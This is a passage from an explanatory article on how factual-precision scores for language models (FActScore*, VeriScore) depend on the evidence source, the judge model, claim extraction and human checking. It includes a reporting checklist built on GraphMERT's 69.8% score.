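| Another judge for short answers | up to a third of the grades changed on one test |
| Running the extractor again | fewer than half of the responses produced an identical list of claims |

With Wikipedia as the source, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to above it. A developer could therefore report either a gain or a loss for the same biographies by choosing the source.

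Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. These percentages group claims by the judge's verdict, whereas t and f in the correction formula group them by true label. The percentages would also change for a model with a different share of correct claims.

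Even a real gain can come from a different part of the system than a reader would assume from the score. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) studied a score that gives credit only when a system labels a claim correctly and submits complete evidence. Switching to a better evidence source raised the score by 9.61 points but label accuracy by only 1.96. When they kept the old labels and replaced only the submitted evidence, the score still rose by 7.92 points. The same could happen with FActScore*, which also combines several tests in one verdict.

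### What to report

A reader needs to know at least eight things to interpret a precision score. The table lists them for GraphMERT's FActScore* of 69.8%, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| Item | GraphMERT's 69.8% |
|---|---|
| Source | the 128-token passage behind each triple |
| Standard | context-only |
| Prompt | also rejects malformed and trivial triples |
| Judge | Qwen3-32B, with slightly random replies |
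| Extractor | GraphMERT, with Qwen3-32B as a helper and a similarity filter |
| Missing verdicts | count as failures, but their number is unknown for this judge |
| Number of claims | 138,201 checks of 109,293 distinct triples |
| Human check | none |

The evaluator should report the full prompt and the exact version of the judge, as well as the number of missing verdicts and the range of scores they allow. Along with the number of claims, the evaluator should give the number of responses or sources, the share of refusals, the averaging rule and an interval that accounts for clustering. Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected and, if it is corrected, giving the judge's error rates for each subject model. If those rates differ clearly between two models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim about which is better.

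For the human check, people should label a random sample of both accepted and rejected triples without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label the same triples, so the evaluator can report how often they agree. In *TripleGrader*, a tool for this work, graders can't see each other's scores for a triple until they have scored it themselves.

A yes-or-no label may not show how much correction a triple still needs. In *TripleGrader*, Lamichhane and Yue (2026) edited triples from four language models to match existing reference sets. They could keep only 10% to 32% unchanged. Another 53% to 71% needed corrections, although some of these only changed names to match the reference set. They also warn that high agreement between graders doesn't prove that a triple is true, because graders can misunderstand the guidelines in the same way.
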